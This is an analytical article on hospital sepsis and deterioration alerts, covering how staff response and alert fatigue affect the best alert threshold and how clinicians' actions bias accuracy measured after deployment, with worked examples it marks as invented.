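Most evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from nonrandomized studies. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies. In the 18 that reported deaths, mortality was 19% lower with an alert system. Only one of the 22 was a randomized trial, and it had 598 patients. The lower mortality reported at UC San Diego and Kaiser Permanente also comes from comparisons that were not fully randomized.

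An alert can lower the recorded death rate from sepsis without saving anyone if it leads doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in the year before an alert, and 20 of them die. The next year, 20 of 100 similar patients die, but the alert also leads doctors to diagnose 25 mild cases, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 20% to 16%. Studies that select patients by their diagnosis are open to this error, while the randomized trials avoid it by including everyone who met the same criteria or entered the same wards.

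Another common error is to credit an alert with an improvement that had already begun. To address this, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) used interrupted time series, which compares outcomes after a launch with the trend projected from before it. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four English hospital organizations studied after they introduced digital sepsis screening. After adjustment for earlier trends and the mix of patients, the fall linked to the alert was statistically significant in only one. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a more encouraging result from an earlier evaluation, with 14% lower mortality among flagged patients.

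An interrupted time series can also show whether an alert's effect fades. If an alert works at first and staff then stop responding, deaths should drop at launch and gradually return toward the projected line. Interviews and focus groups by Honeyford and colleagues suggested that staff used alerts more effectively on general wards than in intensive care. Staff also seemed to use them more effectively where an outreach team was available around the clock and where the alert did not compete with several others. Similarly, physicians at UCLA responded less to a depression alert when they had recently seen many other alerts.

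### Trials of predictive models

Fewer randomized trials have tested machine-learning alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of a septic shock alert that used two prediction models. In one group, 39.0% of patients received early sepsis treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other, and the alert made no material difference to the time to antibiotics or the risk of shock. A more sophisticated model evidently does not guarantee a better result than SCREEN's three-item score. Without a measure of response, these figures can't show whether clinicians ignored the alert or already knew the information it provided.

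A large study of Epic's deterioration model did measure a response, although it compared patients before and after the launch instead of randomizing them. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) evaluated the model in 23,132 high-risk patients at its 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where the software alerts rapid response teams directly. After the launch, the share of these patients who had a team activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk.

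The increase in activations shows that the teams responded, but it may not account for the whole fall in deaths. The adjusted result corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths and about 12 more activations per 100 patients. If the activations alone were responsible, roughly one in four of the additional activations would have to have saved a life. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes in care, or from doctors who acted on an alert without activating the team. The two activation rates also don't show whether the increase lasted.

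A third study, included in the same review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, used the alert threshold as a substitute for randomization. Gallo and colleagues evaluated a program in which a high score on Epic's deterioration model prompted a nurse and a physician to meet about the patient. They compared patients whose scores fell just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert, as long as nobody manipulates the scores. The share of patients who needed an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold.

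This is a large effect, and the meeting may have helped by requiring two people to discuss the alert. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold and may not hold for those at much higher risk. But patients near the threshold are the ones who would start or stop triggering alerts if a hospital moved it slightly. The estimate also depends on the number of alerts staff were receiving at the time, and a lower threshold would give them more.

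## How changing response alters the best alert threshold

Hospitals that worry about alert fatigue usually rely on judgement to account for it when they set a threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where clinicians had disengaged after an earlier screening process produced too many false positives. For its next model, the hospital chose a cutoff meant to avoid alert fatigue and got a sensitivity of 76%, below its 80% target. Whether the lower sensitivity was worth accepting depends on how much better staff respond at the higher threshold. A hospital that knew this could use one of several mathematical models to calculate the best threshold.

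### Two thresholds for the same model

System sensitivity is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the response rate for true alerts. Lowering the alert threshold raises the model's sensitivity but may reduce that response rate.

Suppose that 330 of 10,000 hospital stays involve sepsis and that the software sends at most one alert per stay. The hospital is choosing between two thresholds, A and B. All the numbers are invented.

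| | A (lower threshold) | B (higher threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 45% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 95% |
| True alerts | 205 | 149 |
| False alerts | 1,199 | 484 |
| PPV | 15% | 24% |
| Patients with sepsis reached at 80% response | 164 | 119 |
| Patients with sepsis reached at 50% response | 102 | 74 |

If staff respond to 80% of alerts at either threshold, they reach 45 more patients at A than at B. If A's extra alerts reduce the response rate to 50% while B would have kept it at 80%, they reach 17 fewer at A. If they also answer true and false alerts at the same rate, they would make 702 checks to reach 102 patients at A, compared with 506 checks to reach 119 at B. With B's response rate still at 80%, staff would reach the same number of patients at both thresholds if the response rate at A were 58%, because 58% of 205 is 119.

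The lower threshold (A) reaches more patients than the higher one (B) as long as its response rate is at least 73% of B's (45% divided by 62%). Because only the ratio of the two rates matters, a low response rate is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold. If staff answered only 20% of alerts at both thresholds, A would still reach 41 patients and B 30.

A hospital might still prefer B to spare its staff needless checks. Only 56 of the 772 alerts that A adds are true (7%), which may be below the PPV needed to justify those checks.

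### Random neglect and selective dismissal

The formula uses the response rate for true alerts, but hospitals usually report one rate for all alerts. Suppose staff answered 702 of A's 1,404 alerts, or half. Their response rate for true alerts could still be well above or below half.

| How staff choose which alerts to answer | True alerts answered | False alerts answered | System sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
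| At random | 102 of 205 | 600 of 1,199 | 31% |
| By judging which patients look ill | 184 of 205 | 518 of 1,199 | 56% |

At an 80% response rate, B's system sensitivity is 36%, so A is worse than B if staff ignore alerts at random but much better if they choose well which alerts to act on. Real clinicians fall somewhere in between. At Johns Hopkins, they confirmed 67% of true alerts and 22% of false ones.

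A lower threshold can reach fewer patients than a higher one only if its extra alerts make staff less responsive to high-scoring patients. A flags every patient B flags, plus others with lower scores. If staff ignored all the extra alerts but responded to the original ones as before, A would reach the same 119 patients as B. For A to reach only 102, staff must be answering at most 69% of the true alerts for the patients B also flags, down from 80%.

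Showing staff how strong each alert is could help prevent this. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), the share of alerts that were true rose from 25% for weaker alerts to 66% for stronger ones. Staff who could see the difference might skip the weak alerts without neglecting the strong ones. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a similar approach at an English hospital, with a red threshold that minimizes unnecessary alerts and a lower amber one. But the model's developers chose both thresholds from its accuracy on patient records, which can't show whether amber alerts would make staff slower to answer red ones.

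### Whether response would fall far enough

The evidence on alert volume suggests that a 27% fall in response is possible but unlikely from volume alone. In the TREWS data, timely evaluation was only 6% less likely after a day with unusually many alerts. At UCLA, response to the depression alert was 24% lower among physicians who had seen 334–720 alerts in 90 days than among those who had seen 125–333. The alert volumes of these two groups differ by about the same ratio as A's and B's. The 24% drop is close to 27%, but the UCLA counts include many kinds of reminders, and doubling only the sepsis alerts would increase a clinician's total much less.

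A's lower PPV could matter more. If staff answered a share of alerts equal to the PPV, they would answer 24% at B and 15% at A, and B would reach 35 patients to A's 30. But the clinicians at Johns Hopkins responded far more often than this would predict. Duke, UC San Diego and Kaiser each published results for an alert at a single threshold, so their figures can't show how response would change at a different threshold.

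### A model from weather forecasting

Forecasters face the same choice when they decide how likely a storm must be before they issue a warning. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) worked out the best threshold when the public's response depends on it. In their model, taking precautions costs *C*, and being unprepared for an event causes a loss of *L*. If the response rate is the same at every threshold, the break-even probability for a warning is *C*/*L*, however few people respond.

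Roulston and Smith then assumed that the response rate equals the threshold, so 10% of people respond if forecasters warn at a probability of 10%, and everyone responds if forecasters warn only when certain. In the simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the forecasts are reliable. Sensitivity at a threshold *t* is then 1 − *t*², and the share of events for which people are both warned and prepared is *t*(1 − *t*²).

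| Threshold | Sensitivity | Response rate | Events warned of and prepared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 36% | 80% | 29% |

The last column peaks at a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%, which is the best choice if precautions cost almost nothing. If they cost a tenth of the potential loss, the best threshold is 59%, compared with 10% if the response were constant. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which looks too high for cheap precautions unless false alarms make people less likely to respond.

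The gain from raising the threshold depends on how often the model can make confident predictions. When Roulston and Smith assumed that high probabilities were common and users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, a better threshold cut expected costs by more than half where precautions cost 1% of the loss. When they assumed that high probabilities were rare and users were very intolerant, it saved less than 5%, because users responded only to near-certain warnings and there were hardly any of them.

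Dutta and colleagues found that sepsis models rarely make confident predictions, so raising the threshold might gain little if clinicians are very intolerant of false alerts. But nobody has measured how intolerant they are. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the relationship between threshold and response is poorly understood in forecasting too.

### When staff can check only some patients

Even willing staff can run out of time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service that can handle only a limited number of requests. In the model, some people request the service without an alert, and an alert makes a request more likely. If the service receives more requests than it can handle, it chooses among them at random.

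The example has 100 people whose risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model that ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one. The last three columns of the table give the expected number of sick people who get a check under these assumptions, if each person's score equals their chance of being sick.

| Share flagged | Requests from unflagged people | Requests from flagged people | Sick people reached with 10 checks | With 20 checks | With 40 checks |
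|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 12 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 7 | 18 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 6 | 24 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 4 | 36 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

With 40 checks available, flagging 40% of people produces 30 requests and leaves ten checks unused. Flagging 60% uses all 40 checks and reaches five more sick people.

With only ten checks, flagging more than 10% of people can help, even though flagging 10% already produces 15 requests. At that level, nine of the requests come from unflagged people, whose average risk is only 0.45. Flagging more people adds high-risk requests, which makes each check more likely to go to someone who is sick. This works until the next person flagged has a lower risk than the average person making a request. In the example, that happens when about 29% of people are flagged, where both risks are 0.71. Beyond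 that point, the extra requests crowd out requests from people at higher risk, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

The service should flag either the share of people needed to use all its checks or the share that makes the average request as high-risk as possible, whichever is larger. With 40 checks, these shares are 60% and 29%, so it should flag 60%. With ten checks, they are zero and 29%, so it should flag 29%. If nobody requested a check without an alert, the service would only need to flag enough of the highest-risk people to use all its checks.

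In this example, leaving checks unused loses more benefit than crowding out does. With 20 checks, the service reaches about 14 sick people whether it flags 20%, 30% or 40%. With 40 checks, flagging 30% instead of 60% loses nearly a third of the benefit.

### A simulation of eight New York hospitals

Chan and colleagues then applied the model to records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering using version 2 of Epic's model to put patients on a watch list for a physician assistant, who covers about 200 patients per shift. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 200 patients and varied the number the assistant could check from 10 to 100. They counted a check as a success if the patient developed sepsis within eight hours.

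Policies that always flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. The hospital would need about 67% more checks to make up a 40% loss. But flagging 20% of 200 patients produces about 40 requests and flagging 40% produces about 60, and each policy is close to ideal for an assistant who can make that many checks. For an assistant who could make fewer than about 28 checks, the best policy was to flag only the top 8%.

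The simulation also showed that a more accurate model can be less useful. Epic's model had a higher AUC (0.826) than a model the researchers trained (0.806), but when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model reached 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more. AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including those a hospital would never use, and the researchers' model was better in the range that mattered when few patients could be checked. Chan and colleagues propose replacing AUC with Operational AUC, which averages the share of sick patients reached across staffing levels, with each model using its best threshold at each level.

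The losses from a poor threshold depend on the assistant choosing among requests at random. An assistant who started with the highest scores and worked down would lose little when checks were scarce. Flagging the top 20% would yield about 24 requests for alerted patients, and an assistant with time for ten would see the ten with the highest scores. But Chan and colleagues report that the fixed policies lost up to 50% even when the assistant followed the scores strictly, which is hard to reconcile with their model. If sorting by score works as the model implies, a hospital may find it easier to give staff a ranked list than to find the best threshold.

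The response rates are also less well supported than the patient data. Chan and colleagues got them from a clinical collaborator at the hospitals instead of estimating them from alert logs. The collaborator put the chance of a check at 10% without an alert and 60% with one, the same numbers as in the 100-person example. An increase of 50 percentage points is plausible if a response means looking at the patient, but much less plausible if it means changing treatment. In the SCREEN trial, alerts raised acknowledgment far more than they raised tests or treatment.

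### What a fixed response rate leaves out

In Chan and colleagues' model, the assistant checks 60% of flagged patients, no matter whether the software flags ten or 80 or how many of last month's alerts were false. One extension lets the effect of an alert vary with the patient's score, but not with the number of alerts. The model therefore can't represent alert fatigue, and following its recommendations could make fatigue worse.

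Suppose the assistant can check 40 of 200 patients. At a 60% response rate, the model's best threshold flags 40 patients. If the rate falls to 30%, the model's best threshold flags 100, because more alerts are needed to fill the same 40 places. If those extra alerts push the rate down to 20%, it flags all 200. Flagging more patients would be sensible if the response rate had fallen for an unrelated reason, but if too many alerts caused the fall, the hospital should send fewer.

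Rogers, Boussina and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, also treated response as fixed. They chose a separate sepsis threshold for each of 16 diagnostic categories to minimize costs to Medicare, and tried adherence rates from 50% to 100%. Under one set of assumptions about the cost of false alarms, the estimated savings rose from $3 billion a year at 50% adherence to $4 billion at 100%. The model's "tolerance for false alarms" setting represents the cost of treating patients who don't have sepsis, and does not make clinicians respond less after a run of false alerts.

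### Models in which trust changes

Roulston and Smith suggested that response might depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, built a model of this kind for flood warnings. In their model, a community's trust in the warnings is a number between 0 and 1 that rises after a correct warning, falls after a false alarm or a missed flood, and otherwise stays the same. Trust and the memory of past floods determine how well people prepare when a warning comes.

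In a simulation of 1,000 years of floods at many warning thresholds, very low thresholds led to more damage even when precautions cost nothing, because each false alarm left people less prepared for the next flood. The best threshold was higher when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood did, and lower when the reverse was true. These differences were larger when the forecasts were accurate.

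The same reasoning suggests that two similar thresholds could have very different results in a hospital. In the invented example, threshold A sends 5.9 false alerts for each true one and threshold B sends 3.3. If one true alert restores as much trust as four false ones destroy, trust will rise at B and fall at A. After some months, nurses might trust the alert almost completely at B and ignore it at A. This calculation leaves out missed cases, which nurses may never hear about.

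But no one knows how many false alerts it takes to cancel the trust a nurse gains from one true alert. It could be one, four or 20. It is probably more than one, because clinicians at Johns Hopkins received three false alerts for each true one and still evaluated most alerts. If a single false alert cancelled a true one, their trust would have collapsed. Even for weather warnings, it is disputed whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Sawada and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, and a survey in which people who perceived more false alarms took more protective action.

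### Measuring response at more than one threshold

A February 2026 review, *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, recommends choosing thresholds with the number of beds and staff in mind. A hospital can count both before launch, but it can only learn how clinicians' responses depend on the threshold by using more than one threshold.

A study of how staff response affects the best alert threshold would need to link records of every alert, what staff did about it, and what happened to the patient. Bailey (2012), in *Development of a Business Intelligence Tool*, linked such records at Northeast Georgia Medical Center, where an alert based on vital signs went to nursing supervisors 70–80 times a day although only one or two patients a day deteriorated. Bailey's software combined the alerts with the supervisors' notes on their interventions and with later emergency calls, resuscitations and transfers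 to intensive care. These records were hard to match because a patient might have an alert one day and an emergency two days later. The hospital used only one set of cutoffs, so even complete records could not show how staff would have responded to fewer alerts.

Comparing responses before and after a threshold change could mislead, since staffing and the mix of patients change too. Randomly assigning thresholds would avoid this problem. The hospital should assign them to whole wards, as SCREEN did with its alert, so that each nurse responds to alerts set at only one threshold.

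The software should record scores on every ward, including scores too low to trigger an alert there. Researchers could then compare how often staff on the two kinds of ward respond to patients who score above B. If staff respond less often on the A wards, the extra alerts are harming the patients most likely to be ill. Hiding alerts on a few wards would also show how often staff act without an alert, the baseline that Chan and colleagues had to take from a collaborator. In Stanford's trial, doctors ordered new antibiotics about as often for patients whose alerts were hidden as for the rest.

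A large difference in response rates could be detected quickly. Researchers would need about 65 true alerts at each threshold to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a response rate of 80% from one of 58%, and more to allow for differences between wards. In the invented example, threshold B produces 65 true alerts in about 4,400 stays. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 290 true alerts at each threshold, or nearly 20,000 stays at B.

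The hospital would also have to repeat the measurement, because the best threshold may change after launch. Suppose clinicians initially respond to 80% of alerts at either threshold, and this rate holds at B but falls by 2.7% every two weeks at A, as it did in Embi and Leonard's study of trial-recruitment alerts. A would reach more patients for a little over five months and B would reach more after that, so a three-month trial would favor A.

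## How clinicians' responses distort accuracy measured after deployment

If a hospital recalculates PPV and sensitivity from live alerts, for example to reset its threshold after a year of use, the results depend partly on how staff responded to those alerts. A prompt response can prevent the deterioration that would have made an alert count as true. It can also lead to the tests and treatments that researchers use to decide who had sepsis. Silent tests like the one at Tufts avoid both problems.

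### Events that a response prevents

In an example with invented numbers, a deterioration alert fires for 100 patients, 25 of whom would deteriorate if nobody responded. Clinicians' responses prevent half of those events. Another 15 patients deteriorate without triggering an alert.

| Response rate | Deteriorations after an alert | Measured PPV | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (silent mode) | 25 | 25% | 25 of 40 (63%) |
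| 40% | 20 | 20% | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| 80% | 15 | 15% | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The model is identical in every row, but its measured PPV is highest when nobody responds. If the response rate fell from 80% to 40% over a year, the measured PPV would rise from 15% to 20%. The hospital might conclude that the alert had improved, even though it was preventing five deteriorations per 100 alerts instead of ten. A hospital that required a PPV of at least 18% would withdraw the alert if staff responded 80% of the time but keep it if they responded 40% of the time.

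Engineers noticed a similar problem in industrial control rooms. In *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, Meyer and Bitan (2002) used a process control experiment to show that operators' actions change how often the dangerous event occurs, and so change the warning's positive predictive value (PPV). As an invented example, suppose a warning catches 80% of faults and goes off wrongly in 10% of normal periods. The PPV is 14% for a skilled operator who lets faults develop in 2% of periods, and 47% for a less skilled one who lets them develop in 10%. By the same logic, a ward that treats infections early will have a lower PPV than one that treats them late, if both have the same software and similar patients.

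Staff may know that an alert is more accurate than the hospital's data suggest. A nurse who answers an alert and finds a patient with falling blood pressure knows that the alert was correct, but if treatment then keeps the patient out of intensive care, the hospital's database would count it as false. If managers sent staff a monthly positive predictive value calculated from that database, nurses could learn to discount an alert that was working.

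### Labels that a response creates

The opposite bias arises when the definition of sepsis depends on what clinicians ordered. Chan and colleagues' study of New York hospitals used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's criteria, which combine organ dysfunction with evidence that a clinician suspected infection, such as a blood culture or an antibiotic order. A nurse who answers a false alert and persuades a doctor to order cultures may therefore cause the alert to be counted as correct.

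In another invented example, 15 of 100 patients with an alert meet the sepsis definition whatever staff do, and 10 more meet it only if someone responds to the alert. The measured PPV is 23% at an 80% response rate and 19% at 40%. Here, a lower response rate makes an unchanged model look worse. The higher figure is closer to the truth if the 10 extra patients had real sepsis that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but the lower one is closer if they had minor illnesses that doctors treated only because of the alert.

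*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) relates this to verification bias, a long-known problem in which a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination. It also gives the example of hospital readmissions, where a prediction can become partly self-fulfilling if emergency doctors are more likely to readmit patients whom the software has rated high-risk.

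The net direction of the bias therefore depends on the outcome. A good response should mostly lower the measured PPV when the outcome is cardiac arrest, but may raise it when the outcome's definition requires an antibiotic order. When the outcome is unplanned transfer to intensive care, which many deterioration models predict, a good response could raise or lower PPV, because early treatment prevents some transfers and an alert can prompt others. These two effects could cancel, so PPV could stay steady even if clinicians' response to alerts fell sharply.

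A prediction can also cause the event it predicts if it leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model estimates the patient's chance of survival at 9%, but doctors reserve an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. Sepsis alerts usually prompt more treatment. But a deterioration alert can also lead to palliative care, as at Kaiser Permanente, and some of the deaths that follow may reflect a decision to stop aggressive treatment.

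### Retraining on records the alert has changed

Hospitals that see accuracy fall may retrain the model on recent data, which can worsen the problem. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that retraining may not be the best response and recommend including the treatment in the model.

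In the example with 25 expected deteriorations, 15 still occur when clinicians respond to 80% of alerts. A model retrained on those records would predict a 15% risk for such patients. If the hospital alerts at a predicted risk of 20%, these patients would stop triggering alerts, and their actual risk would return to 25%.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that is accurate but harmful. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score could settle at 30%. Doctors would then give a milder treatment than the patient needs, leaving the risk at 30%, as predicted.

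Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used simulation to estimate how much clinicians' responses distort measured accuracy. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked.

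| Simulated scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Hospital builds a mortality model after it has used a kidney injury model | Specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| Hospital runs both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The researchers held sensitivity at 90% in the first two scenarios, so lower specificity means more false alerts for the same number of true ones. The last two scenarios matter to any hospital that runs separate sepsis and deterioration alerts, because a response to one alert can prevent the event that the other predicted. The ranges are wide partly because the results depend on clinicians' responses and the effect of treatment, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know these in advance. The researchers found no updating method that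 worked in every case and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* also stresses the need to track the patients whom predictions affected.

### Accurate alerts that prevent little

Even a PPV free of these biases wouldn't measure how much an alert helps patients. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) explain in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that the number of true alerts in past records is only an upper limit on the number of events that responding could prevent. Two models with equal sensitivity could differ greatly in value if one flags patients whom treatment can still help and the other flags patients too ill to benefit.

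They illustrated this with a simulation in which each "patient" is a point on a line. A steady push and random gusts move the point to the right, and crossing a set mark counts as a bad outcome. The treatment is a strong push to the left, which comes too late if the point is already moving fast. They estimated PPV from records without treatment, then simulated a trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

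| Predicted risk that triggers an alert | PPV from untreated records | Alerts in the trial | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 907 | 606 |
| 40% | 80% | 495 | 74 |
| 60% | 72% | 152 | 0 |
| 80% | 62% | 24 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% slightly improved the PPV but prevented almost 90% fewer outcomes, because most alerts then came too late. The last row must partly reflect chance, since 24 alerts can't prevent 27 outcomes, but the difference between 606 and 74 is too large to be due to chance. The simulation exaggerates how suddenly treatment stops working. Still, a sepsis alert that fires only once a patient is obviously in shock would also have a high PPV and little benefit.

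Silent-mode figures have a related limitation when the software can send several alerts about one patient. In a live system, treatment after the first alert would change the patient's later scores, but silent-mode records show only what happened when nobody responded to that alert. Schuler and colleagues applied Kaiser's deterioration model to past hospital stays and found that a threshold of 4% would have produced 61,753 first alerts but 406,987 alerts in total if the software alerted every hour. About 85% of the alerts therefore came after the first, when a response could have changed the scores. They recommend counting only the first alert for each patient, which gives a fair estimate of workload if the software mutes the rest.

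### What live systems have shown

To measure these biases directly, researchers would have to compare the same model's accuracy with and without clinicians' responses. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected data that could have supported such a comparison for *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients*. They studied VitalCare, a deterioration model, at a hospital in Jeonju, South Korea, during a winter when staff could not see its scores and again a year later, when they could. The table shows the results for general wards.

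| | Silent winter | Live winter |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed oxygen order within two hours of a first high alarm | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Laboratory test ordered within two hours of a first high alarm | 12.3% | 21.9% |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care per 1,000 admissions | 69.4 | 60.7 |

Staff evidently did more after an alarm when they could see it, including ordering extra laboratory tests, and fewer patients then needed intensive care. Both changes could affect measured accuracy. The model uses laboratory results when they are available, so the extra tests would also have changed later scores.

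The fall in transfers amounts to about 50 patients in the live winter, when there were 541 first alarms at the moderate level. If all 50 avoided transfers were among those patients, the share transferred would have fallen by about nine percentage points, enough to change a decision about the threshold. But the two winters were a year apart, so the fall may have had other causes, and it was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. Several of them worked for the software's maker. They reported one AUC for both periods combined, 0.865 on the wards, so readers can't tell whether accuracy appeared to change once staff began to respond.

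Responses to an existing alert can also bias its comparison with a new one. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live test on 2,625 patients in which the amber alert had a PPV of 45%, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. If nurses were already acting on high NEWS2 scores, as is routine in English hospitals, they would have prevented some of the events that NEWS2 predicted. This would lower NEWS2's PPV more than that of a new model whose alerts nobody had acted on. The 29-point gap is probably too large for this effect to explain fully, but the effect could matter when the difference between two alerts is smaller.

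### Outcomes that do not depend on orders

The easiest remedy is to choose an outcome that clinicians can't create by ordering something, such as death or cardiac arrest. This removes the bias from labels but not the bias from prevention, because a good response also prevents deaths. Deaths are rare too (fewer than 20 per 1,000 admissions at the hospital in Jeonju), so a hospital would need many more patients to compare two thresholds. Many of the deaths would be unrelated to sepsis.

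Laboratory results are more common, but someone still has to order the test. A hospital could reduce verification bias by taking blood from a random sample of patients, whether or not they had an alert. Many patients who are well would then have needless blood tests.

Expert review can address both biases if the reviewers judge the patient's condition at the time of the alert. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method and illustrates it with patients recovering from pancreatic surgery. Reviewers decide whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery using only the observations and results available by six in the morning, so nothing staff do later can change their answer. They don't see the model's output or learn what happened next. The sample includes patients with and without later complications.

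For a sepsis alert, reviewers would decide whether the record showed good reason to suspect sepsis when the alert fired. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the work is slow, although Yang and colleagues suggest limiting manual review to a sample. The method also doesn't measure how well the alert predicts sepsis, because an alert that fires six hours before any visible sign would count as false even if the patient later developed sepsis. The record still reflects earlier care, since a worried nurse measures vital signs more often and so gives reviewers more evidence.

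### Adjusting for who was treated

A hospital could instead use unanswered alerts to estimate what would have happened without responses. It can't simply take the PPV of those alerts, because staff tend to answer the alerts for sicker patients. Suppose that 50 of 100 flagged patients look ill and 50 look well, and that without a response, 40% of those who look ill and 10% of those who look well would deteriorate.

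| | Look ill | Look well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alerts | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unanswered alerts | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Deteriorations after unanswered alerts | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Estimated deteriorations if nobody had responded | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The PPV of the unanswered alerts is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, well below the true 25%. Weighting corrects this by counting each of the 10 patients in this group who looked ill as five patients, so their 4 deteriorations become 20. The 3 deteriorations among those who looked well are weighted up to 5 in the same way, which gives the correct total of 25.

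This method works only if the record contains whatever influenced the staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, notes that clinicians probably respond more often when a patient is more obviously unwell or infected, or when a shift has more staff, and that each of these also affects the outcome. A hospital may have staffing records, but it seldom records how ill a patient looked. The method also fails if staff answer every alert for patients who look ill, because the data then contain no similar patients whose alerts went unanswered. Feng and colleagues point out that this is more likely when the model is accurate.

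A further difficulty is that the weights depend on how often staff respond to each kind of patient, which can change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with TREWS. It is hard to anticipate how clinicians' trust will change. If staff in the example began answering 35 of the ill-looking patients' alerts instead of 40, that group would have 15 unanswered alerts, 6 of them followed by deterioration. With the old weights, those 6 would count as 30, and the estimated PPV would rise from 25% to 35% even though the model had not changed.

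The 2022 paper proposes avoiding weights by tracking the outcomes of untreated patients with the same score over time. These patients' risk may differ from that of all patients with the score, but if the difference stays constant, a change in their outcomes still reveals a change in the model. Alert fatigue could change the difference. If staff answered only 20 of the alerts for patients who looked ill, the unanswered group would include more sick patients and its PPV would rise from 17.5% to 25%. A hospital would need to know that staff were responding to alerts consistently before relying on this method.

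### Periods in silent mode

Temporarily switching the alert off gives the hospital a sample of patients whose outcomes the alert did not influence. A system that flagged 58 patients a day, as the Epic model did at Tufts, would flag about 810 in two weeks. If staff would otherwise have responded to 40% of alerts, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, they would miss the chance to prevent about 40 deteriorations in that time.

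Two weeks may also be unrepresentative, for example during a flu outbreak. Spreading shorter silent periods across wards and seasons would help. Staff who have come to rely on the alert may be less watchful while it is off than they were before its launch, so a silent period would not exactly recreate the original conditions. The break could also make staff more responsive when the alerts resume, particularly if they had become desensitized, in which case response rates from just after a silent period would not be typical.

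### Withholding some alerts at random

Hiding a random share of alerts lets researchers compare similar patients over the same period. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the patients without scores a holdout set and propose retraining the model only on their records. They stress that patients who had scores but were not treated can't adequately replace the holdout set, because clinicians chose whom to leave untreated.

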